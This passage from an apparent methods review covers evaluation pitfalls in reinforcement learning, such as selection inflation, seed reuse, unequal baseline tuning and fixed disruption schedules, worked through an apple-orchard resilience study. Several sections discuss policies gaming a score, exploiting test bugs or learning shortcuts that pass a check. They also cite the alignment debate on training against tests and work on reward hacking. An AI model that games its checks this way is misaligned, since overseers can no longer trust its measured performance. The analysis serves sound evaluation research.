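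The researchers compared the hybrid agents with a pair that moved at random, a pair trained by PPO with a plain reward of 1 per apple, and a pair trained by QMIX. QMIX trains agents as a team by combining their individual estimates of future reward into one estimate for the group. With a reward of 1 per apple, the QMIX agents settled in parts of the grid without apples, so the researchers raised the reward to 10. They made one adjustment to QMIX but chose the hybrid method from dozens of candidates, and some of the hybrid method's lead could come from that difference in effort.

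Over 500 episodes, the hybrid agents scored significantly higher on resilience than the random and PPO agents, but did not differ significantly from the QMIX agents. They beat all three competitors on apples eaten and episode length. They ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, and in most episodes the orchard lasted the full 5,000 steps. The researchers compared the methods using the Mann–Whitney test, a test of whether values from one group tend to exceed values from another, and corrected for multiple comparisons.

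The tie with QMIX is probably not due to a shortage of episodes. With 500 episodes per method, the test would usually detect a difference if a randomly chosen hybrid episode beat a randomly chosen QMIX episode 55% of the time. So any difference in resilience is probably small, although the two methods clearly differ in how much their agents eat. QMIX might tie because it is measured against a low reference, if the researchers compared each method with its own undisturbed run and the QMIX pair harvests modestly in calm conditions. In that case, the tie is due more to a weakness of the score than to a strength of QMIX.

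An episode ends when the orchard is bare, so a pair that strips it by step 2,000 never faces the second and third disruptions. The methods with the most collapses therefore faced fewer disruptions on average. Separate results for each type of disruption would help, but the main text pools all three. The agent failure lasts only 150 steps, 3% of the episode, so it could have had almost no effect on the pooled figures, however well the agents handled it.

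The main text also doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each method. If all 500 hybrid episodes came from one trained pair, the significance tests show only that this pair did better than one PPO pair, not how another pair trained the same way would do.

Some of the paper's claims go further than its results support. In the conclusion, the researchers name QMIX among the baselines that their method consistently improved on, which is true for consumption and episode length but not for resilience. In the January abstract, they credited the hybrid strategy with significantly improving robustness. They have since rewritten the abstract to describe sustained collective behaviour, fewer collapses and preserved performance, which fits the results better.

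### The larger orchard

The second experiment used a 16-by-16 grid with four agents and three trees. A tree disappeared permanently once the agents had taken all its apples, and regrowth could bring the total back only to 16 apples, about one tree's worth. The researchers ran 50 episodes of 2,000 steps for each method and removed apples at step 300.

| Method | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Last apple eaten |
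|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 22.93 ± 4.77 | 1,923 ± 263 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 16.74 ± 4.50 | 1,450 ± 625 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.274 ± 0.293 | 14.51 ± 3.47 | 760 ± 361 | 50 of 50 |

The hybrid agents again had significantly longer episodes and higher cumulative reward than the PPO agents. The difference in resilience, 0.889 against 0.814, was not significant.

This time a shortage of episodes may well be the reason. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap in resilience is about a sixth of the typical spread between episodes. To have a good chance of detecting a gap that small, a study would need roughly 500 episodes per method, ten times as many as the researchers ran. The gap in apples eaten is about 1.3 times the typical spread, so 50 episodes are more than enough to detect it.

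The resilience scores vary more than they could if every episode scored between 0 and 1. With an average of 0.889, their standard deviation would then be at most about 0.32, but the table lists 0.395. Some episodes must therefore have scored above 1, better than the undisturbed reference. Losing apples doesn't normally raise the score, so these results presumably come from lucky regrowth or a low reference. An average that includes them is an unreliable measure of recovery.

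### Reading the pattern

The results are fairly good evidence against pure gaming of the resilience score. If the hybrid agents had mainly learned to exploit that score, it should be where their advantage was largest, but their clearest gains were on apples eaten and on keeping the orchard alive. Resilience was the only measure on which they failed to beat QMIX, and the only one on which they did not clearly beat PPO in the larger orchard.

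The PPO result strengthens the case. The PPO agents were trained only to eat apples, yet they ate fewer than the hybrid agents, which also had a second goal. Greedy agents that share an orchard can easily reduce their own harvest this way. The learned reward seems to have restrained the hybrid agents enough that both ate more in the end. Alternatively, the PPO agents may have trained too briefly. They trained for 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, or half a million steps in total, which is few for this field, and a plain reward might need more.

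None of the favourable measures is fully independent, though. Cumulative consumption is an indicator inside the resilience score, and the hybrid reward is given partly for eating. Cumulative reward and last-apple events were among the criteria for choosing the configuration. Episode length was not an explicit criterion, but it measures almost the same thing as last-apple events because an episode ends early when the apples run out. The results for the larger orchard are consistent with this. If the 25 PPO episodes in which an apple survived ran the full 2,000 steps, the other 25 lasted 900 steps on average.

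Even consumption is mostly the same finding. The hybrid agents ate 37% more apples than the PPO agents, but their episodes were also 33% longer. Dividing average consumption by average episode length gives about 11.9 apples per 1,000 steps for the hybrid agents and 11.5 for the PPO agents, so they harvested at nearly the same rate. The larger orchard therefore supplies one strong and important result, that the hybrid agents kept their food supply alive more often. That result appears in three columns of the table, but it shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

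An earlier set of figures fits this reading. Chacón Chamorro (2025), in *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado*, a talk two months before the paper, showed how often agents ate the last apple under different rewards. The rate was 59.8% for random agents and 28.5% for the standard reward. For the learned rewards it varied enormously:

| Form of the learned reward | Margin-based fitting | Probabilistic fitting |
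|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted features | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Linear | 4.2% | 39.5% |
| Neural network | 8.8% | 12.2% |

According to Chacón Chamorro, average consumption stayed stable across the methods. The slides don't specify the disruptions, but stable consumption would be expected if it was measured in the ordinary 1,000-step episodes. Keeping the tree alive increases consumption only if the episode continues long enough afterwards, and the final test was five times as long as those episodes.

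One of the learned rewards, at 39.5%, did worse than the standard reward, so ranking by resilience evidently doesn't guarantee a useful reward. The choice of configuration also mattered a lot. The researchers suspect that 500 trajectories were too few for the linear and neural versions, which have to learn from the whole grid. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the linear version did well with one fitting method and badly with the other. Luck in training could account for part of that gap.

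If the talk's figure comes from 1,000-step episodes, the longer test explains more than half of the increase from 1.8%, for handcrafted features with margin-based fitting, to the later 13.2% under the new disruptions. A pair with a 1.8% risk of collapse in every 1,000 steps would have an 8.7% risk over 5,000 steps. The rest of the increase could come from the added disruptions, a first figure that was low by chance, or both.

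### How much of the gain came from the features

The successful reward draws on its designers' knowledge of the orchard, encoded in handcrafted features, as well as on the score. It encourages agents to keep their distance from each other and to stay where apples are plentiful without competing for them. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues themselves call this version the least general of the three forms and the most dependent on expert knowledge.

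This affects how one reads the researchers' maps of where the agents spent their time. The PPO agents crowded into the same corner and competed for the same apples, and the QMIX agents gathered in the opposite corner. In the hybrid pair, one agent roamed widely while the other stayed near the right-hand edge and harvested with little movement. The researchers describe this as an emergent division of roles and note that it is consistent with the features. The particular roles may have emerged, but the designers rewarded the agents for keeping apart, which tends to produce separation.

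The agents may really be better at keeping the orchard alive, but mainly because someone gave them sensible hints about how to share it. That would be neither gaming nor learning from the score. The researchers reply that the ranking was still needed to set the weights, and that the same features don't automatically yield suitable policies without it. The main text gives no figures for agents trained on those features with other weights, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the ranking.

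## How much of a gain comes from choosing the best run

In the apple study, the learned rewards led to very different rates of collapse, but we can't tell from one figure per reward how much of that spread was luck. The same doubt applies to any result that researchers report because it was the highest of several. Selection inflation is easier to deal with than most such problems, because a reviewer can often estimate it with a little arithmetic and researchers can remove it by training again.

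### The highest of 27 equal candidates

A *configuration* is the full set of choices made before a training run starts, such as the form of the reward and the size of each learning step. Suppose a team trains once with each of 27 configurations, the same as the number of learned rewards in the apple study. Suppose also that all 27 are equally good. Each would average 0.70 over many training runs, and the standard deviation of single results is 0.05.

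The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best configuration is therefore expected to score about 0.80. If the team trains it again, the expected score is 0.70, because the whole lead of 0.10 came from selecting the highest result.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand, so even a small search inflates results noticeably. Reducing the noise helps more than trying fewer candidates. If the team trains each of the 27 configurations four times and compares averages, the inflation halves because the standard deviation halves to 0.025.

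Usually some configurations really are better than others. If their true averages vary with standard deviation τ, and luck adds noise with standard deviation σ, the expected real share of the winner's lead is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With τ and σ both at 0.05, the best of 27 configurations will look about 0.14 better than average, and half of that gain is real. A reviewer can apply this formula only if the paper reports the score of every configuration and the scores from repeated runs of at least one.

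Results in reinforcement learning often don't follow a normal distribution. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one standard algorithm 250 times to balance a pole on a cart. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250, for an average of about 89. If 27 identical configurations were each run three times, there would be a 52% chance that at least one succeeded in all three runs and so appeared to average about 250.

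Luck of this sort can also change which algorithm seems best. Patterson and colleagues established the correct ranking of four algorithms from 250 runs of every configuration, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. On Acrobot, a simple control task, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers with three runs and 22% of those with 30. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that overfitting in hyperparameter search typically does mild damage, but that in about 10% of cases the selected configuration did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

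### One good policy or a good method

Showing that a trained policy is good takes different evidence from showing that a method produces good policies. Someone who plans to use one particular policy only needs to know that it is good, and testing it on many new episodes can confirm that even if it came from a lucky training run. A claim about the method has to hold across training runs.

Suppose researchers train *k* policies and test each on *m* episodes. The uncertainty about the method's average score, as a squared standard error, is

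$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{k\,m}$$

For example, the training spread might be 0.05 and the episode spread 0.40, which is close to the spread of the resilience scores in the larger orchard. With 500 episodes of one policy, the standard error is then 0.018 for that policy's average but 0.053 for the method's. Even a million episodes of that policy would not bring the method's standard error below 0.05. Splitting the original 500 episodes evenly across ten policies would bring it down to 0.024.

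*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats a language model's test prompts as repeated measurements of one trained policy, so testing on more prompts can't replace comparing independently trained seeds.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best agents. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds. The second run evidently produced a capable policy, but as a method the program failed on two of the three seeds. The reported average of 965 is far from all three scores, and the reported 141-fold improvement over the original algorithm depends on a single seed.

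### Settings that failed on new seeds

Some of the best-known measurements of this problem in reinforcement learning are in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023). Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu tuned PPO, the algorithm from the apple study, on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-jointed arm above a certain height. The score is the number of steps it takes, so lower is better.

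The researchers tuned eleven settings with a budget of ten full training runs. The tuners included random search and DEHB, an evolutionary tuner that tries many configurations in short runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. The tuners scored each configuration by its average over one, three, five or ten seeds. The researchers then retrained the winning configurations on seeds not used in tuning.

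| Seeds used in tuning | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, unseen seeds | Random search, tuning | Random search, unseen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

The random-search figures look like ordinary selection inflation. With one tuning seed, the winner took 59 more steps on unseen seeds than in tuning, but the gap disappeared with ten tuning seeds.

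The DEHB figures are harder to explain by luck. An Acrobot episode stops after 500 steps, so an average of 465 means almost every run on unseen seeds failed. If a configuration succeeds in one run out of ten, it will succeed on five tuning seeds in a row about once in 100,000 attempts, and the tuner can't have tried nearly that many. Eimer and colleagues describe the gap as overfitting to the tuning seeds. Some other difference between the tuning and test runs probably also contributed.

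Tuning on more seeds didn't reliably improve results on unseen seeds. DEHB's results on Acrobot got worse as the number of tuning seeds rose from one to five. On Pendulum, another control task where lower is better, random search scored 168 after tuning on one seed, 159 after three, 398 after five and 150 after ten. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. The results also varied so much between repetitions that some of these differences may be noise.

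Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) later measured the noise on a much larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, training ten algorithms on 114 sets of recorded behaviour. In 92% of the combinations they analyzed, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds, so a broad search usually finds real improvements. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Each configuration's score includes the luck of its seed, so many of the differences that decide which of these top configurations a paper reports may be luck.

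Several recent studies keep tuning and test seeds apart, but others still report the score they used to pick the winner. *RLDiscover* ran each search's five finalists on three seeds and reported the one with the highest average. When the searches started from strong public implementations, the evolved programs beat their starting points on all nine tasks, though some of that gain may come from choosing the best finalist.

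Even if none of the finalists were better than the starting program, the best of five would still beat it on a given task with probability 5/6, and on all nine tasks about 19% of the time. Without selection, winning all nine by chance would happen only 0.2% of the time. Six of the nine gains are also smaller than the combined spread between seeds.

Selection can't explain all of the searches' gains. One search that started from a weaker version of PPO raised the score on a hopping-robot task from 1,920 to 3,526, far more than the spread between seeds. Three of four evolved programs also beat the baseline on most of the tasks that weren't used to evolve them. There is good evidence that the searches really improved on weak starting points, but much less that they improved on strong ones.

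### Selecting by a test and training on it

The cases so far use the score only to choose among finished policies. Developers can also train a policy to raise the score. In 2025, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, debated whether selection is just a weaker form of such training.

If a team's training ideas produce a good policy 10% of the time, then 10 of every 100 policies are good and 90 are bad. With a test that correctly classifies 90% of good policies and 90% of bad ones, 9 of the good policies pass, and so do 9 of the bad ones. If the team discards every policy that fails and keeps the first one that passes, that policy has a 9/18, or 50%, chance of being good.

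Now suppose the team rewards policies during training for passing the test, and that a bad policy needs only a small change to pass but a large one to become good. Training will probably find the small change. Nearly all the policies will then pass, but still only 10% will be good, so the test will no longer distinguish good policies from bad ones.

The 50% figure assumes that each policy is an independent draw. In practice, one team's ideas may all share the same flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first policy passes, the probability that it works is still 50%. But if the first policy fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the probability is back at 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A team that reports only the policy that passed therefore leaves out information the reader needs.

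The main reply is that training on a test can also make good policies more common. Bayes' rule, written in odds, separates the two effects:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

The first factor on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how well the test separates good policies from bad ones. The second is the base odds, before anyone runs the test. With selection alone, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the base odds are 1:9, so the final odds are 1:1, or 50%. Suppose that training on the test raises the base odds to 1:1 but lowers the likelihood ratio to 2. The final odds are then 2:1, or 67%, which is better than selection alone achieved with the original test.

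Training is the better choice whenever the base odds rise by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio falls. In this example, the base odds rise ninefold and the ratio falls by a factor of 4.5. If the base odds had risen only to 1:4, the final odds would have been 1:2, and selection would have been better.

The reply has some merit for robustness. Agents can hardly learn to recover from damage they never encounter, so training under disruptions will often raise the base odds. But the reply assumes that training moves policies towards real recovery before it finds a shortcut. The pass rate can't show which happened, so someone has to check the passing policies with an independent measure.

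### Where a search for the highest score falls

Most teams try many configurations, or save many checkpoints during one training run, and keep the one that scores highest. They don't train directly on the score or stop at the first policy that clears a fixed bar.

Keeping the best of many random policies weakens the protection that random selection offers. Suppose one policy in 1,000 exploits a bug and gets a perfect score of 1, while no other policy gets above 0.9. The chance that at least one policy exploits the bug is 2% among 20 random policies and 95% among 3,000, and whenever that happens, one that does will be chosen. A team that kept the first policy above 0.8 would usually end up with one that doesn't exploit the bug, as long as such policies reach 0.8 reasonably often.

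A guided search is closer to training than a random search is, because it uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. It can reach an exploit through a series of small improvements, whereas a random search would have to find the exploit by chance. But a guided search usually adjusts only a few settings, while training adjusts every weight in a network, so the search is less able to fit the quirks of the test.

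Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, compared random search with a guided search, CMA-ES. Both looked for extra rewards that would help agents learn two small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Each search tried 120 candidate rewards and scored each one on three seeds per puzzle. CMA-ES worked in batches of ten, shifting each new batch towards the candidates that had scored well. Metoyer then retrained agents with the top three candidates from each search, on ten new seeds per puzzle.

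The scores of all three guided-search finalists fell, from an average of 0.69 to 0.56, while those of all three random-search finalists rose, from an average of 0.57 to 0.63. Guided search went from leading by 0.12 to trailing by 0.07.

Selection inflation predicts the fall, and a guided search may be more exposed to it because it keeps returning to regions that scored well partly by luck. But selection inflation also predicts a fall for the random-search finalists, and their scores rose. Candidates in the same batch shared seeds, so an unusually hard or easy set could have shifted the scores of whole batches. Metoyer treats selection inflation (the winner's curse) as an explanation proposed after the fact, and cautions that one run of each search can't rank the two methods.

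*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) includes results for GEPA, a tool that repeatedly revises a language-model program and keeps versions that score well on a set of validation questions. With 16 validation questions, the chosen program appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but its real gains, measured on separate questions, were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 validation questions, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9 points.

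These figures are roughly what chance would produce if all the candidates were equally good. If a program's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 16 questions has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of a hundred equally accurate programs would score almost 30 points above average by chance, and GEPA had collected 114 programs on one task and 80 on the other. A bigger validation set reduced the noise and left GEPA with only about ten programs to choose from.

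Choosing the best run inflates the score much less when the search is random and the test set is large. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language classifiers. In each round they drew 30 random configurations and compared the one that did best on the test data with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data inflated the average score for all 40 model-dataset pairs, but in 35 of them the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

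This suggests the problem is small, but a bias smaller than the noise can still matter, because averaging over many runs reduces noise without reducing bias. Accuracy on a fixed set of labelled examples is also much steadier than reinforcement learning results. Fregonara and colleagues note that searches that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps, and they don't recommend tuning on test data.

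### Fresh seeds, fresh training and equal effort

The easiest remedy is to decide before tuning which seeds will be used to choose a run and which will be used for the final test. Eimer and colleagues recommend listing both in the paper. They count every source of randomness, including the environment, the starting positions, the network's initial weights and the tuner itself. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts its tuning seeds at 100,000, so they can't overlap with the evaluation seeds.

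Test seeds give unbiased scores only if nobody has used them to make a choice. Metoyer used ten new seeds per puzzle to pick each search's final winner, so Metoyer counts those scores as part of the selection too and ran the final comparison on twenty further seeds.

To support a claim about a method, researchers need to retrain the chosen configuration from scratch, not just test it on new episodes. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, did this for seven algorithms and five games with hidden information. They tried 50 configurations of each algorithm in each game on three seeds, then retrained the best five on ten new seeds. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes a version with more training runs, using 20 seeds for each of 30 configurations and then 100 new runs of the winner on most tasks.

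The number of retraining runs a study needs depends on how noisy the task is. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, two runs with different seeds gave a 95% confidence interval that extended on average about 90% of the mean score in each direction. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five. Five runs can therefore confirm that a score on a typical task there has doubled, but not that it has risen by 10%.

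A team with little computing power can give more runs to promising configurations. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, start with two runs of a configuration and add more, up to twenty, only while it could still be the best. Their method also penalises configurations whose results vary a lot between runs. To test it, they first trained 512 configurations 50 times each for each of 19 combinations of algorithm and task. The method used fewer runs than giving every configuration twenty, but it struggled on tasks where hardly any configuration worked. The winner still needs a final test on new seeds, because extra runs during the search reduce selection inflation but don't remove it.

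Baselines should get the same tuning budget as the new method. If a team reports the best of 54 configurations of its own method but a single run of a baseline, and scores for both have a standard deviation of 0.05, its method will look about 0.11 better even if the two are equally good. With 54 configurations each, both scores are still too high, but by roughly the same amount, so the difference between them is little affected. If one method's scores vary more, that method gains more from selection, and the comparison is biased in its favor.

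When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test data and its competitors only on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor that had been ahead. When they tuned all the models on the test data, only two did.

Fair tuning can overturn accepted results. Rudolph and colleagues found that the specialised algorithms for their games did not outperform well-tuned general ones, including PPO, which earlier papers had typically presented as a weak baseline. Omi and colleagues found that tuning reversed the ranking of two established algorithms across 49 datasets. They suggest 25 to 50 configurations per algorithm as a practical budget. By that standard, QMIX was tuned very little in the apple study, where it received a single adjustment.

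The final score doesn't reflect the failed trials during tuning. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that researchers discard these trials once they have found the best configuration. That is harmless if the goal is only to solve the simulator, but for a robot that has to learn in the real world, each failure would have real consequences.

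A team that lacks the resources to tune its baselines can make the comparison fairer by fixing one configuration of its own method before seeing any results, or by reporting the average over all the configurations it tried alongside the best. Patterson and colleagues propose a stricter rule, in which each algorithm gets one configuration for all tasks. When they applied it to six small tasks, an algorithm that had looked reliable when tuned separately for each task did worse than random play on two of them.

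## What a fixed disruption schedule lets a system learn

Retraining on new seeds changes where the agents start and which apples grow back, but a disruption scheduled for step 500 still happens at step 500. A method can therefore score well on every new seed partly because its agents have learned the schedule.

Suppose policy A always keeps 60% of its reference performance after a disruption. Policy B keeps 90% if the disruption falls between steps 480 and 520 of a 1,000-step episode, and 40% otherwise. The resilience score counts performance before the disruption as 100%, so with the disruption at step 500, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.95. An experimenter who tests only at step 500 will choose B.

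If the disruption instead comes at a random step, with every step equally likely, A still averages 0.80, but B averages only about 0.71. B would average 0.70 if it kept 40% everywhere, and its good window adds little because only 4% of disruptions fall inside it. To match A, B's window would have to stretch from step 300 to step 700.

Testing at one other time can miss the problem. If the experimenter moves the disruption from step 500 to step 900, B scores 0.94, almost the same as before, although it now keeps 40% of its performance instead of 90%. The longer head start hides the loss. To avoid this, the experimenter can work back from an indicator's score J to the share of performance the policy kept:

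$$q = \frac{T J - t_d}{T - t_d}$$

Here T is the length of the episode and *t<sub>d</sub>* is the step of the disruption. For B, this gives 0.90 at step 500 and 0.40 at step 900.

### Ways to tell the time

To behave like B, agents need some sign that step 500 is near. The simplest sign is a clock in their input. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's choices, showed that it relied heavily on the on-screen timer. They also highlighted clouds and background textures, which scroll backwards as the character moves forwards. The timer and the scenery track progress closely enough for the agent to use them, even though they don't cause that progress.

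Removing the clock doesn't help much if the network has a memory. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to measure the gap between two flashes on a screen (up to 1.7 seconds, or 100 frames) and wait equally long before moving their gaze to a target. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did this almost perfectly, even for gap lengths they hadn't seen in training. Activity in the network rose during the gap and fell during the wait, like a counter. The agents learned just as well when the recurrent part kept its random starting weights, so a network may need very little training to keep time.

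Agents without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. They moved their gaze along the same path in every trial and used their position on the path to track how much time had passed.

A newer experiment resembles the apple game more closely. In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) built a grid kitchen where an agent puts an onion in an oven and can collect the soup only after a fixed, hidden interval. Recurrent agents with enough memory learned to time the interval, while agents without memory showed only limited ability to do so. Memoryless agents may have done worse here than in the gaze task because the kitchen has at most 15 squares, which gives them few distinct positions to count with.

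### Preparing for a known moment

Agents that can tell the time can stop eating before the disruption and let the tree fill up, with almost no penalty to their resilience score. If each of two agents normally eats an apple every ten steps and both stop at step 400, they give up 20 apples by step 500. The score still counts those 100 steps as perfect, and the fuller tree grows back faster after the removal. If the disruption could come at any time, the agents would have to eat less throughout the episode, which would reduce their harvest.

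Most training methods discount distant rewards, which limits how early agents learn to prepare for a disruption. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Deverett and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Learned preparation is therefore most likely in the last hundred steps or so before the disruption.

This may not count as gaming. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) define cooperative resilience to include anticipating a disruption and preparing for it, and agents that stop eating at step 480 do both. Some real disruptions, such as planned maintenance, also follow a timetable. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that real systems have no separate training and evaluation environments, and by default they evaluate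 the same policy being trained.

That is reasonable for a system that keeps learning where it works. But an experimenter usually picks step 500 for convenience, and it corresponds to nothing in the intended use. A fair test of anticipation would give the agents a sign they would also have in use, such as a thinning tree. The number of steps since the episode began usually isn't such a sign.

### One kind of damage

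A fixed schedule usually repeats the disruption's type and severity as well as its timing. Agents can then learn a response that suits only that damage. Li and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of disruption often does not carry over to another. The same happens with fixed layouts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulated arms that had to press buttons. When the buttons stayed in the same places, the agents relied mainly on the felt position of the arm and paid little attention to where the buttons were. The paper compares this to muscle memory and interprets it as possible overfitting.

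The removal rule in the apple study has a regularity of this kind because it always spares at least one apple. Suppose each apple has a one-half chance of disappearing. A tree with 16 apples then loses half of them on average, a tree with two loses 38%, and a tree with one loses nothing. If the score compares each run with its own undisturbed version, a nearly bare tree will look resilient on the apple indicator. The agents in the final test kept the orchard alive more often than their competitors, so they evidently didn't learn to keep trees nearly bare. Agents trained directly on the score could easily learn to do this.

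### The ranking carries the date into the reward

The agents in the apple study probably had limited ability to anticipate disruptions directly. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues define each agent's policy as a function of the game's current state, and they don't list a step count as part of that state. An auditor should still confirm in the code that the network doesn't receive one.

Without a clock or a memory, the agents would have to infer the time from the grid. Two agents on 64 squares can stand in about 4,000 arrangements, so in theory they could count 500 steps by following a fixed route that never repeats an arrangement. In practice the agents start on random squares, and PPO policies normally pick moves partly at random, so one unplanned step would throw off the count. The number of apples is a rougher guide to the time. If the agents gradually reduce the apples on the tree, a low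 number suggests that step 500 is near, but random regrowth makes that unreliable too.

The ranking of trajectories is a more plausible route because it needs no clock. In an invented recording X, the group keeps 65% of its reference performance from the disruption onwards. In a second invented recording, Y, performance falls to 20% and then regains 20 percentage points every 100 steps until it reaches 100%.

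| Disruption at | X keeps | Y keeps | X scores | Y scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 65% | 68% | 0.825 | 0.84 |
| Step 800 | 65% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.88 |

If the disruption comes at step 500, Y ranks higher because it has time to recover fully. If it comes at step 800, X ranks higher because the episode ends before Y has recovered. A reward learned from the first ranking will favour states common in Y, and one learned from the second will favour states common in X. An agent trained on either reward would receive no information about time, but the timing of the disruption would still shape what it learned to seek.

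This effect is limited because the learned reward gives a state the same value whenever it occurs, and the ranking compares totals over all 1,000 steps. Something that helps only between steps 480 and 520 covers only 4% of the steps in those totals, so the reward can hardly single it out. The reward is more likely to suit disruptions that leave 500 steps for recovery. The researchers could check this by recording new random runs with the removal at various steps, ranking them, and fitting the reward again. For the version with handcrafted features, they would need to compare only a handful of weights.

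The final test used new disruption times, which is some evidence that the gains don't depend on step 500. Those times were also fixed, but the agents couldn't have prepared for them, because nobody had trained or selected them on that schedule. However, the fixed schedule meant that the removal always came first and the agent failure always came after two other disruptions. If agents did worse during the failure, the cause could be the failure itself or the earlier damage.

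The team's earlier paper, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, doesn't fill this gap. Its nine scenarios vary the number of disruptions and the share of apples removed, but not when the disruptions happen.

A fixed time is also harmless if the agents go through the disruption only once. In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021), which includes a version of the apple game, the disruption comes after 100,000 training iterations. The networks have a memory, but agents can't learn to expect a change they have never been through.

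### What happened in Atari games

Atari games provide some of the clearest measurements of how much a learner can gain from an environment that repeats itself. In the simulator that most researchers used in the 2010s, nearly every game began in the same state each time it was played, and the same moves always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit this. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried and replays the best one so far, occasionally deviating at random to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

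The remedy was random action repeats, also called sticky actions. At every step there is a 25% chance that the simulator ignores the agent's new move and repeats the previous one. The researchers ran the Brute and DQN, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the repeats:

| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
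| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without repeats. Adding repeats cut the Brute's score by 96% on Asterix and about 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN lost 11% on Asterix and nothing on Space Invaders.

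Both algorithms also trained with the repeats, so the table shows that memorising stops working in a less predictable game. It doesn't show what happens when an agent trained in a predictable game faces an unexpected change. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which the paper reproduces, comes closer to testing that. One version of their method, which had memorised the deterministic games, did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness. Another version, trained with some randomness, handled random changes better but scored lower without them. A team that starts varying its disruption times can likewise expect a lower score at step 500, and that drop alone doesn't justify going back to a fixed time.

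Randomising a game helps little if the part a system can exploit stays predictable. Some researchers started each Atari game from a random position, but methods like the Brute still did well because everything after the start remained predictable. The apple game has random starting squares and random regrowth, but neither makes a removal at step 500 harder to predict.

Random repeats also do little harm to fair comparisons. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turned them on by default. Scores usually fell, but the stronger of the two algorithms tested stayed ahead.

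The Atari, gaze and kitchen experiments show that learning systems can exploit regular timing. None of them trained agents on a disruption at a fixed step and then moved it, so they don't show how much of a typical resilience score comes from learning the schedule.

### Random timing can still leave a clue

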